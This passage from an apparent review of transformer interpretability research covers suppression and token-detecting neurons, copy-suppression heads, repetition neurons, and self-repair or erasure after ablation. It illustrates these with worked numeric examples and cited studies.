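They assign suppression neurons to the last stage because these neurons are densest there and the entropy of the prediction generally falls towards the end of the network. Entropy is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. It is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

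Sharpening seems to contradict the account of the year neurons, which make the model less confident about a likely class. But the same output weights can do both. Suppose that a neuron lowers the logit of "1970" by 1 in two texts, and that only three tokens are possible:

| | 1970 | Paris | the | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Text A, after | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
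| Text B, before | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Text B, after | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

In text A the neuron suppresses the leading token, which flattens the distribution, while in text B it suppresses a competing token, which sharpens it. For small changes, suppressing a token raises the entropy *H* if the token's probability is above *e*^(−H) and lowers it if the probability is below. Here that threshold is 0.54.

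Suppression therefore need not produce the general fall in entropy that Lad and colleagues report. If a model's last layers mostly suppressed leading tokens, we would expect entropy to rise there.

Entropy is also a poor test of whether a neuron corrects overconfidence about a class. Suppose that 30 years share a probability of 0.6 equally, and one other token has the remaining 0.4. Lowering the logits of all the years by 1 reduces their total to 0.36, so the model is less confident that a year comes next. But the entropy falls from 2.71 to 1.86 nats, because probability has moved from 30 tokens to one. A fall in entropy at the end of the network is therefore compatible with both accounts.

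Lad and colleagues also tried to cause sharpening directly, by running each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating layers from the second half of a model lowered the entropy of its output, and repeating those at 80 to 90% of its depth also improved benchmark scores. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth, but the repeated layers also contain attention heads, so the experiment does not show that the suppression neurons are responsible for the sharpening.

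### Tests of the stages in 2025 and 2026

Later work gives clearer evidence for a division into stages than for a separate final stage of suppression. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) repeated and skipped blocks of layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. It found boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when a block straddled layer 6, but skipping layers after layer 25 had little effect on accuracy.

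The redundancy of the late layers is consistent with an ensemble, in which no single layer is essential. The late layers may still change the probabilities, because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer is most likely. For example, a neuron that lowers the leading answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the score.

*No Free Swap* (2026) swapped pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium on 100 prompts. Swapping neighbouring layers had little effect on the output for 22 of the 23 pairs (an average KL divergence below 0.10), but swapping the first two layers gave a divergence of 2.60. This test therefore found no sharp boundary where suppression takes over. If a neuron in one layer promotes years and a neuron in the next suppresses them, their direct effects add up to the same total in either order. The order matters only if the later neuron responds to the earlier one's output.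 The small effects of swapping therefore suggest that neighbouring layers in GPT-2 medium work largely independently, as the ensemble hypothesis requires, although an average over whole layers could hide a few neurons that depend on the order.

Other models may be different. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. If a layer's output depends on the previous layer's errors, its neurons are making corrections, not adding independent estimates to a simple average.

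Looped models offer another test of sharpening, because they can run the same neurons several times. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, most of these models have their prediction and suppression neurons mainly in closing layers that run only once. Ouro has no closing layers, and its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the repeated block. Yet the entropy of the prediction did not fall meaningfully from one loop to the next in Ouro or the other models, unlike when layers are repeated in ordinary models. Ouro learned to loop during training, and the first layers of each new loop seem to turn the token prediction back into a more general representation, which could undo any sharpening.

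The same paper describes the network with a three-stage scheme from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. One "refinement" stage covers everything the later layers do to the prediction, so the scheme doesn't need a boundary between promotion and suppression. Lad and colleagues say that their boundaries are approximate and that several stages can occur in one layer.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers of gated models do feature engineering, and they ask whether the late depletion neurons also belong to a particular stage. But the late enrichment neurons they examined reinforce predictions already in the residual stream, so promoting the most likely token can also sharpen the prediction.

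## Do neurons that detect a token stop it from being repeated?

Some neurons in early layers respond to a single word and appear to suppress that same word, which should make the model less likely to repeat it immediately. Researchers inferred the suppression from the neurons' output weights. The main experiments on repeated text ablated other neurons, so the results don't show whether the single-word neurons prevent repetition. There is stronger evidence that an attention head suppresses words already in the text.

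### Neurons that respond to one word

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero, so a neuron is either off or positively active. The researchers ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of text and code, recorded which neurons were active, and looked for token-detecting neurons in three steps:

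1. They selected neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. For each neuron, they listed the tokens that activate it at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. They kept the neuron if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

A neuron would fail this test if it responded to "school" only in sentences about education, or if it responded to every "school" but also to many other words. The list in the second step can contain more than five tokens because rare forms of a word add few activations.

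The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token-detecting neurons, about 0.2% of its neurons. They detect more than 10,000 tokens, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary, and each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't. Voita and colleagues searched the first half of the network and found these neurons there, whereas suppression neurons are concentrated in the last few layers.

Two of their examples show what the output weights look like:

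| | "School" neuron | "Weather" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 10 | 5 |
| Detects | "school", "schools", "schooling" and other forms | "weather", with and without a capital or leading space |
| Promotes most | girl, boy, House, district | patterns, conditions, pattern, condition |
| Suppresses most | Forms of "school" | The fragments "antry" and "bart", then forms of "weather" |

The "school" neuron makes "school district" more likely and "school school" less likely. The "weather" neuron promotes words that often follow "weather", and also "proof", which completes "weatherproof".

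More than 80% of the token-detecting neurons have output weights that point away from the tokens that activate them, compared with about half if the directions were random. But this percentage is based only on the sign, so it includes neurons that barely affect their own tokens. It could also include neurons that lower all logits about equally, which would hardly change the probabilities. The two example neurons are more convincing because they promote likely next words while suppressing the detected token.

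### Removed or merely buried?

The residual stream starts as the current token's embedding and ends as a prediction of the next token. Voita and colleagues argue that token-detecting neurons explicitly subtract some of that embedding. In the older view, no component removes the embedding, and it becomes a small part of the total only because later layers add so much else.

Suppose the stream's dot product with the vector for "school" starts at 12, and the normalization scale grows from 2 to 20 by the end of the network. If later layers write nothing along this direction, the dot product stays at 12 but its contribution to the logit falls from 6 to 0.6, so the embedding is buried without being removed. If early neurons also subtract 10 from the dot product, the contribution falls to 0.1. Since removal and burial both shrink the contribution, researchers would have to track the dot product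 before normalization to tell them apart.

The OPT study doesn't settle how much each process contributes. It recorded whether each neuron was active but not how strongly, so it can't show how much of the embedding the neurons subtract.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found separate evidence that models lose information about the current token early. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, they studied names and words that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B split into several tokens. At the last token of such a name or word, information about the current and previous tokens quickly disappears in the early layers. By "erasure" they mean this loss of information, rather than one component cancelling another's output. Their finding doesn't identify the neurons responsible.

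Subtracting the embedding also doesn't necessarily remove all information about the token from the residual stream. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that projecting out a token's embedding direction removes only that direction, and that the stream can carry information about the token in others. A model could therefore stop the word "school" from influencing the output directly and still use the information that "school" was the latest token.

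### Why a model might remove the current token

OPT has tied embeddings, like GPT-2, so the embedding that starts the residual stream favours predicting the current token again. This prediction is usually wrong, because words rarely repeat back to back.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that training shapes a tied matrix mainly for its output role. They compared the tied matrix of one OLMo-1B model with the separate input and output matrices of another. After a linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine of 0.719 with the output vectors and 0.525 with the input vectors. The early layers of a tied model therefore start from a vector that training has fitted more to predicting tokens than to representing them as input.

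In GPT-2 Small, the original token embedding seems to do slight harm after the first MLP block. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, subtracted it from the residual stream at that point, and the average loss on 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044. The first block evidently passes on the information about the token that later layers use. But the improvement is tiny, so the leftover embedding does little harm by the end of training, perhaps because other components already compensate for it.

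This reason for removal doesn't apply to models with separate (untied) input and output matrices, which according to Lopardo and colleagues include Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and the larger Qwen3 models. In the untied OLMo-1B, a token's input and output vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.012 before alignment, so the embedding hardly raises the token's own logit. The early loss of information in Llama-3-8B therefore needs a different explanation. The model may replace the pieces of a word with a representation of the whole word.

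The OPT neurons may also have a simpler function. After "school", the word "district" is common and another "school" is rare. A neuron that stores which words follow "school" would learn to promote "district" and suppress "school", even if the stream contained no embedding to remove. In a tied model, both functions produce the same output weights. In an untied model, researchers could compare a token-detecting neuron's output weights with the token's input and output vectors. The weights should point away from the input vector if the neuron removes the embedding, and away from the output vector if it prevents repetition.

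It isn't clear how many models have such neurons in their early layers. Gerstner and Schütze contrast the OPT result with their 12 gated models, where neurons whose weights oppose what they detect are mostly in later layers. They note that the two methods differ, so the OPT neurons might not count as depletion neurons under their definition. The contrast may also be weaker than it looks, because when Oh and colleagues took actual activations into account, nearly all first-layer neurons in the gated OLMo-1B opposed what they detected.

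### From output weights to repetition

A token-detecting neuron is active only at the position where the model reads its token, so it directly affects only the very next prediction. The "school" neuron can make "school school" less likely, but it has no direct effect on whether "school" appears again ten words later. It could have an indirect effect if attention heads at later positions read the altered stream, but we can't tell from its output weights whether this happens. Gerstner and Schütze therefore go further than the evidence when they describe the OPT neurons as suppressing repetitions.

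People who complain that language models repeat themselves usually mean repeated phrases or sentences. In a loop such as "the school is open, the school is open", the word after "school" is always "is", so making "school" less likely immediately after it appears does nothing to stop the loop.

The weights are also a less reliable guide this early in the network, since the "school" neuron is in layer 10 of 64.

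An ablation could test the weaker claim that these neurons prevent immediate repetition. Researchers could set the "school" neuron to zero whenever the model reads "school", then measure the total probability that the next token is any of the forms the neuron detects. If the neuron prevents repetition, this probability should rise more than it does when they ablate comparable neurons that are active at the same positions. They could then ablate many token-detecting neurons at once, let the model generate text, and count doubled words separately from repeated phrases. If only doubled words increased, the result would support the interpretation of the weights but would not show that the neurons prevent loops.

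### Experiments that count repeated text

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, carried out this kind of experiment on neurons that drive repetition. They used Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3.2-3B and a Japanese model, and had each generate 1,000 texts that fell into a loop. A text counted as repetitive if the same ten-token sequence appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. For each neuron, they compared average activations just before and just after the repetition began:

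score = average activation over the 30 tokens after the start − average over the 30 tokens before it

They called the neurons with the highest scores repetition neurons. Most were in the last layers, with a second peak in the middle of the network. Setting them to zero from the start of the repetition reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Ablating random neurons had a smaller effect. Adding 1 to the repetition neurons' activations in normal text caused more repetition than doing the same to random neurons. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began copying earlier ones.

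These results show that individual neurons can influence repetition, but they provide little evidence about token-detecting neurons. The score averages over texts that repeat many different phrases, so a neuron that responds only to "school" would rarely score highly.

The method could also group together neurons with opposite effects. Suppression neurons seem to fire when the token they suppress is likely, so a neuron that counteracts repetition might become more active as a loop continues. It would then score highly and count as a repetition neuron. Ablating the whole group reduced repetition, so the neurons that promote it must have had more influence overall, but the group could still include some that counteract it.

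Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured what else a model loses when its repetition neurons are ablated. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to recognise patterns such as "XHXH". Ablating 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered the share of patterns it recognised by 38 to 68 percentage points, depending on the task. Ablating late repetition neurons also reduced repetitive output by up to 40%. Ablating middle-layer neurons reduced repetition too, but ablating 250 of them lowered recognition by only 1.5 to 7 points. The late neurons evidently help the model continue useful patterns as well as unwanted loops, so a drop in repetition alone doesn't show that a neuron's main function is to cause repetition.

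Other studies suggest that repetition has several causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that attention heads contribute differently when the prompt already contains repetition than when the model falls into a loop by itself. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) studied inputs such as a long run of "the". It found that in Llama 2 and other models, a few neurons give these repeated tokens unusually long vectors in the residual stream, and ablation confirmed the neurons' role. That experiment examined how models process repeated input, not whether they avoid producing repetition. A test of token-detecting neurons should therefore include more than one kind of repetition.

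### Copy suppression by an attention head

Attention heads can lower the probability of a word long after it appeared, because they read from earlier positions. McDougall and colleagues studied head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, which is in the second-to-last layer. They call its mechanism copy suppression:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
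2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes against the vector for "love", which lowers that token's logit and leaves more probability for "war".

The head and the token-detecting neurons respond to different things:

| | Token-detecting neurons | Head L10H7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OPT | GPT-2 Small |
| Position in the network | First half | Second-to-last layer |
| Active when | The model reads the token | Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text |
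| Main evidence | Output weights | Weights, behavior on text and ablation |

The "school" neuron responds to "school" whether or not the model is about to repeat it. L10H7 responds to the model's prediction, so it can avoid suppressing a word that the model isn't about to copy.

The weights fit this account for most of the vocabulary. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most in 84.7% of cases. For 95.7% of tokens, when the token is predicted, the head attends to that same token more than to any other. On real text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of the cases where the head attended to it substantially. Sometimes the head suppresses a related form even more strongly, such as "prison" after "prisons". The tokens it suppresses least include "of" and "the", which have to recur in almost any text.

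The figure of 76.9% comes from an ablation that keeps only copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues limited the head to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and kept only the part of its output that directly suppressed those tokens. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals:

share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression ÷ KL divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

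If ablating the direct effect changes the predictions by 0.0100 on average and the restricted head changes them by 0.0023, copy suppression explains 77% of the effect.

This is much stronger evidence than the OPT neurons' output weights, but the percentage depends on the measure. Measured by the absolute change in loss, copy suppression explains only 45%. The same procedure gives more than 50% for many other late heads, so a high score doesn't by itself identify a copy-suppressing head. L10H7 lowers the loss on average, but it raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on.

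McDougall and colleagues also tested L10H7 on repeated sequences of random tokens. Other heads, called induction heads, find the previous occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. L10H7 suppresses that token more strongly than any other head they compared. This is close to a test of repetition, but it measures the head's direct effect on logits, not how often the model repeats itself when it generates text.

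Tied embeddings can make a model tend to predict the current token again, and such heads could develop partly to counter this. But McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which have untied embeddings, so tying can't be the only reason. In the published version of the paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also found copy-suppressing heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B, with much smaller direct effects than in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression among them.

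Copy suppression doesn't always correct an earlier component's output. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small models in which the copying and copy-suppressing heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output or be responding to a copying error. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, L10H7 comes after heads that copy names from earlier in the text, so it can read their output.

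## When does suppression count as erasing an earlier component's work?

A later component erases an earlier one's work when it lowers a token's logit because the earlier component raised it. Two components that push the same logit in opposite directions may instead be responding to the text independently. To check, researchers alter the earlier component and measure whether the later one's output changes. They have found erasure this way in late MLP layers, attention heads and some individual neurons. It is still unclear whether those neurons are the same ones that researchers identify as suppression neurons from their output weights.

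### The causal condition

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple example. An early component adds *x* to a token's logit, and a later component responds by adding −0.7*x*, which leaves a net gain of 0.3*x*. If we ablate the early component, the later one has nothing to respond to, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. The other 0.7*x* counts as self-repair, which they define as:

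self-repair = change in the logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

With *x* = 2, this is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4.

Suppression doesn't count as erasure if a third component causes both the promotion and the suppression. For example, the phrase "was born in" might activate one neuron that promotes years and another that suppresses them. Ablating the first neuron would then leave the second one's output unchanged.

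A later component can also compensate by adding support that it didn't give before. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace a severed one. The table compares the three cases, using invented numbers for a head that adds 2 to a token's logit:

| | Later component before the ablation | Later component after it | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
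| Erasure | −1.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Hydra effect | 0 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Common cause | −1.4 | −1.4 | −2 |

Erasure and the Hydra effect change the logit by the same amount, so researchers also have to measure what the later component contributes in each run.

A model can give the same answer after an ablation even if no later component responds. If the correct answer leads by 2 because two components each add 1, removing either one still leaves a lead of 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which ablation results look like self-repair although the network has no repair mechanism.

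### Late MLP layers and the Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues ran their 32-layer Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time and recalculated each later layer's direct effect on the model's top token. The sum of the changes in these effects is the compensation for that ablation.

In normal runs, some late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the token, these MLP layers lowered the logit less, as we would expect if they were erasing that layer's contribution. A common cause can't explain this change, because the researchers altered only the attention layer. In their examples, a later attention layer also increased its support for the token, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. One ablation can therefore reduce erasure and produce the Hydra effect at the same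 time.

How much attention and MLP layers each contribute to the compensation depends on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations in early layers, later attention layers contribute more. By layer 22, the MLP response predicts the compensation better than the attention response does, and at layer 23 almost all the compensation comes from MLP layers erasing less.

Layer 23 is also where compensation follows the loss most closely, with a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explaining 92% of the variance in compensation. This figure measures how predictable the compensation is, so it could be just as high if only a tenth of the loss were always restored. At middle layers, the two mechanisms together restore about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an attention layer there that directly adds 1 to the top token's logit would therefore lower that logit by only about 0.3.

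This model learned to compensate without dropout in its training, so dropout can't be necessary, though earlier researchers had suggested it as the cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work without them.

### Erasure by individual neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, using ordinary text, and measured the logit of the token that actually came next. Self-repair was common in the later layers of several model families, but it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so ablating a head that promoted the correct token made that token's logit rise.

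To look for erasure by neurons, researchers ablated head L10H11 in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M. Pythia runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so no other component lies between this head and the neurons of the last MLP block. The researchers took the 2% of tokens on which that block compensated most for the ablation, and for each token picked the neuron that contributed most to this repair. Most of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The block as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only whole layers would have hidden the neurons' suppression.

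Picking the neuron with the largest repair guarantees that its contribution rose, but not that it was negative to begin with. The negative starting contribution is therefore the evidence for erasure over the Hydra effect. However, a strongly active neuron can lose much of its activation after almost any disturbance. The evidence would be stronger with a control that disturbed the neurons' input by the same amount in an unrelated direction.

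Next they ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the neurons in the final MLP block by how much they repaired. In Llama-7B, the top neuron restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the block has 11,008 neurons. (The cases are the 2% of tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect, and the ranking is separate for each token.)

A few neurons can thus do much of the repair, but other neurons respond too. The researchers estimate that about 60% of the neurons in a final block barely respond, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out. The top neurons' repairs can therefore add up to more than the block's total. In GPT-2 Small and the two Pythia models, the top neurons typically had negative effects before the ablation. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron did so on average, which suggests that the other leading neurons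 added support instead of withdrawing suppression.

The neurons also change from prompt to prompt. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that did most to repair L10H11 on each token, no neuron appeared on more than 16% of the lists. That rules out a general-purpose repair neuron. But some neurons recur far more often than chance, since each of the block's 3,072 neurons would appear on only 0.3% of the lists if they were random.

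### Repair by the final normalization

Some of the apparent repair comes from the final normalization rather than from later neurons or heads. Components often write in similar directions, so ablating one tends to reduce the residual stream's norm. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges the remaining logits, as in the earlier test of a year-suppressing neuron. Rival tokens' logits rise too, so measuring repair by the correct token's logit can overstate how much of its lead over them the model keeps.

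Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, a figure they treat as a rough indication. They limited each token's percentage to between 0% and 100% because the raw values were often extreme. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalization restores the whole effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the total repair is 0.6, restoring 30% of the direct effect accounts for half of the repair.

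The ablation method also matters. When one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M was ablated on the tokens it promoted most, the normalization scale shrank in about 91% of cases with resample ablation and in every case with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization or avoiding zero ablation, because some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model in a state that no text would produce.

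### Are erasure neurons suppression neurons?

Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection but don't test it. If each suppression neuron acts on its own class of tokens, different neurons should respond when a head promotes a year than when it promotes a pronoun. This would explain why the repairing neurons vary between prompts.

A suppression neuron has output weights that lower a coherent class of tokens, whatever causes it to fire, whereas an erasure neuron responds to what an earlier component wrote, and the token it lowers needn't belong to any coherent class. The year-suppressing neurons in GPT-2 medium fire when a year is likely to come next. They could be responding to earlier components that promote years, or directly to the cues in the text that make a year plausible. The depletion neurons of gated models are ambiguous in the same way, because their weights show what they counteract but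 not which component wrote it.

Researchers could settle whether suppression neurons erase an earlier component's work by identifying the neurons by their weights, then subtracting that component's output from only those neurons' inputs. If they do erase its work, they should then suppress the tokens it promotes less strongly.

The closest experiment so far is by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four gated models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. They used only the weights to select directions that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. These directions are MLP neurons, parts of attention heads, or combinations of MLP weights. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

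They then set the core to values between its activation on the original statement and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The contribution of each later direction followed a nearly straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Here λ measures the core's signal. It is 1 in the normal run, −1 when the core has the opposite statement's activation, and 0 halfway between. The constant b is the direction's contribution at the halfway point. If the slope γ is negative, the contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and the researchers call the direction a counterweight. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 had a positive slope and 13 had no reliable slope. In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's contribution to the correct verdict rose from −2.1 in the normal run to +3.9 as the researchers reversed and then exaggerated the core's signal.

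That Gemma neuron meets both conditions for erasure because it opposes the verdict in the normal run and its opposition depends on the core. A negative slope alone isn't enough. A direction with b = 3 and γ = −1 contributes +2 in the normal run and +3 when the core's signal is gone, which is the Hydra effect. The counts are also weak evidence of how common erasure is, since Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and selected directions with readable lists of tokens. They didn't check whether those directions have the skewed effects on the vocabulary that define prediction and suppression neurons.

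Evidence from whole layers suggests that erasure and suppression neurons can occur separately. Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's output the next layer received. The more the next layer received, the more strongly it wrote in the opposite direction, so neighbouring layers meet the causal condition. MLP blocks seem to make most of these corrections. But the corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, while suppression neurons are concentrated in the last few layers. The researchers found no such pattern in GPT-2, which has many suppression neurons. An average over whole layers could still miss erasure by a few late neurons.

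### A standing response or a backup?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response called "repair" is always present and that ablation merely exposes it, although the word suggests that a model detects damage and reacts to it. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of λ predicted those at two intermediate values left out of the fit, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution should instead stay flat until the core's signal fell below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues claim a linear fit only for λ between −1 and 1, because the response levels off beyond full reversal.

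They also point out that an ordinary ablation can do more than remove a signal. Suppose that the core's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The halfway point is 2, so an activation of 0 corresponds to λ = −2 for the true statement. Setting the activation to zero changes it by 3, while replacing it with the value for "false" changes it by only 2. The larger change might by itself make a later neuron switch from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, so that the neuron looks like a backup.

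Still, some components do behave like backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the correct name. Ablating all three lowers the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

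To confirm that the backup heads did part of the repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads and held the backup heads at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the researchers fixed the normalization scales, so normalization doesn't explain the backup response.

These heads supported the correct name even before the ablation, so they were not erasing the main heads' work. Ahmad and colleagues found negative slopes in seven of the ten heads they could test on the same task, but a negative slope is consistent with both backups and erasers. Both may respond this way permanently, since a backup could always react to the same cue. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads start copying names if they receive the residual stream that the main heads normally read. They suggest the main heads normally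 write a signal that the task is done, which keeps the backups from acting.

### Testing erasure with two ablations

Ablating both components together gives another test. In the example with contributions of +2 and −1.4, ablating the later component raises the logit by 1.4 whether or not it is an eraser. The difference appears in the other ablations:

| | Ablate the earlier one | Ablate the later one | Sum of the two | Ablate both together |
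|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −0.6 | +1.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Independent opposition | −2 | +1.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If the components are independent, the effects of ablating each one alone add up to the effect of ablating both. If the later component erases the earlier one's output, the sum is larger than the joint effect, because each single ablation stops the same suppression and the sum includes it twice.

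*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) provides data for this test from three Pythia models that had to infer a labelling rule from examples. Some attention heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. In one setting, zero-ablating the supporting heads lowered the correct label's lead by 0.25 nats, ablating the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and ablating both groups together left it unchanged. Across all six settings, the sum of the two separate effects differed from the joint effect by at most 0.09 nats. The two groups seem to act independently in opposite directions, even though most of the suppressing heads come after at least one supporting head and could have used its output.

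The mean-ablation results are less clear. In five of the six settings, the sum of the separate effects exceeded the joint effect by up to 0.17 nats, as erasure would produce. In the setting with the largest gap, ablating the suppressing heads alone had an effect of 0.28 nats, so partial erasure remains possible. Whatever its cause, the suppression hurt performance on these tasks, since zero-ablating the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

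### Which component gets the credit?

When a later component erases part of an earlier one's output, ranking components by ablation will underrate what the earlier one wrote, and ranking them by direct effect will overrate how much the model's output depends on that component. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether to credit the component that acts in the normal run or those that compensate after it is ablated.

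Opposing contributions are large in ordinary predictions. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the direct effects of individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The negative contributions to the predicted token's logit totalled a median of seven times the net contribution. For a net contribution of 1, that means about +8 from some components and −7 from others. Oskin attributes most of this opposition to maintaining the residual stream rather than to components that favour another token. Because negative direct effects are so common, they are not evidence of erasure without an intervention.

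Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, show how such upkeep can mislead researchers. They studied GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, and tracked how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream. For an output vector *h*, they measured:

share remaining = (stream · h) ÷ |h|²

The output of one attention head in the first layer stayed almost intact through the second layer, but only a 0.12 share remained after the third layer's attention block. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to this output and together removed about 91% of it.

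To test whether this was erasure, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the information that the six heads copy, without changing where those heads attend. The share remaining after the block was then 0.91, so most of the removal depended on the first head's output. This is erasure in a broader sense than in the logit examples, because the later heads remove a vector whether or not it promotes any token.

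The vector still directly affects the logits, since it happens to align with some token vectors. One of these tokens is " bottom", which the model correctly predicts after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The first head's direct effect seems to favour " bottom" over " top". But this apparent contribution stayed about the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the sentence to choose the word. The same replacement strongly changed the contributions of other heads that seemed important.

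The later heads can be misread in the opposite way. They clear away a vector that had little to do with " bottom", but a researcher who looked only at logits might conclude that they suppress that word. On ordinary text, they removed an average of 0.61 for every 1 that the first head appeared to add to the gap between the model's top two tokens. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking direct effects on prompts with different correct answers and combining these checks with activation patching.

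## Does the final layer hold back correct answers to avoid overconfidence?

When a model completes a statement of fact, its last layer often makes the correct answer less likely. Lv and colleagues call this a universal mechanism against overconfidence. They found this drop in several models but didn't check whether the answers were too probable before the last layer. More recent work suggests that late layers do correct overconfidence in some models, though not necessarily in the way Lv and colleagues propose.

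### The drop in the last layer

For their main test, Lv and colleagues used the same 225 prompts as in their work on countries and capitals, made by putting 15 countries into 15 templates such as "Don't forget, the capital of France is". They applied the logit lens in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small (numbering starts at 0), before the attention block, between the attention and MLP blocks, and after the MLP block, where the lens gives the model's real output.

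The capital's average probability falls from 32.88% to 13.41% in the attention block, then to 5.53% in the MLP block. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick missed this decline in earlier work because they tracked only the answer's rank.

In a second task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "iPhone is developed by". The probability of the correct company falls from 54.93% to 19.00% in the last layer. Lv and colleagues also report suppression in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. This is consistent with Chinchilla, where late MLP layers push down the top token.

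"Universal" is too strong, though, because the last layer of Llama-2-7B's chat version makes the correct answer more likely overall. In both the base and chat versions, the last layer's attention heads raise the capital's probability and only the MLP lowers it. The MLP's effect is larger in the base model, where the final probability is 29.11%. In the chat model, the MLP lowers the probability from 82.40% to 76.60%, which is a smaller change than the increase from the attention heads.

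### Two proposed causes

Copy suppression seems to explain little of why the capital's probability is held down. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 is active on these prompts, but it and a similar head in layer 11 mainly suppress the country, which is already in the text. When Lv and colleagues removed the information about the country from both heads' outputs, the capital's probability rose only slightly.

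Lv and colleagues then noticed that most heads in the last layer attend mainly to the first token of the prompt. Researchers often treat such heads as idle, since a head's attention must add up to 1 and has to go to some token, but these heads still write to the residual stream. Some promote frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, while others promote letters and word fragments unrelated to the question. Lv and colleagues propose that these outputs dilute the answer.

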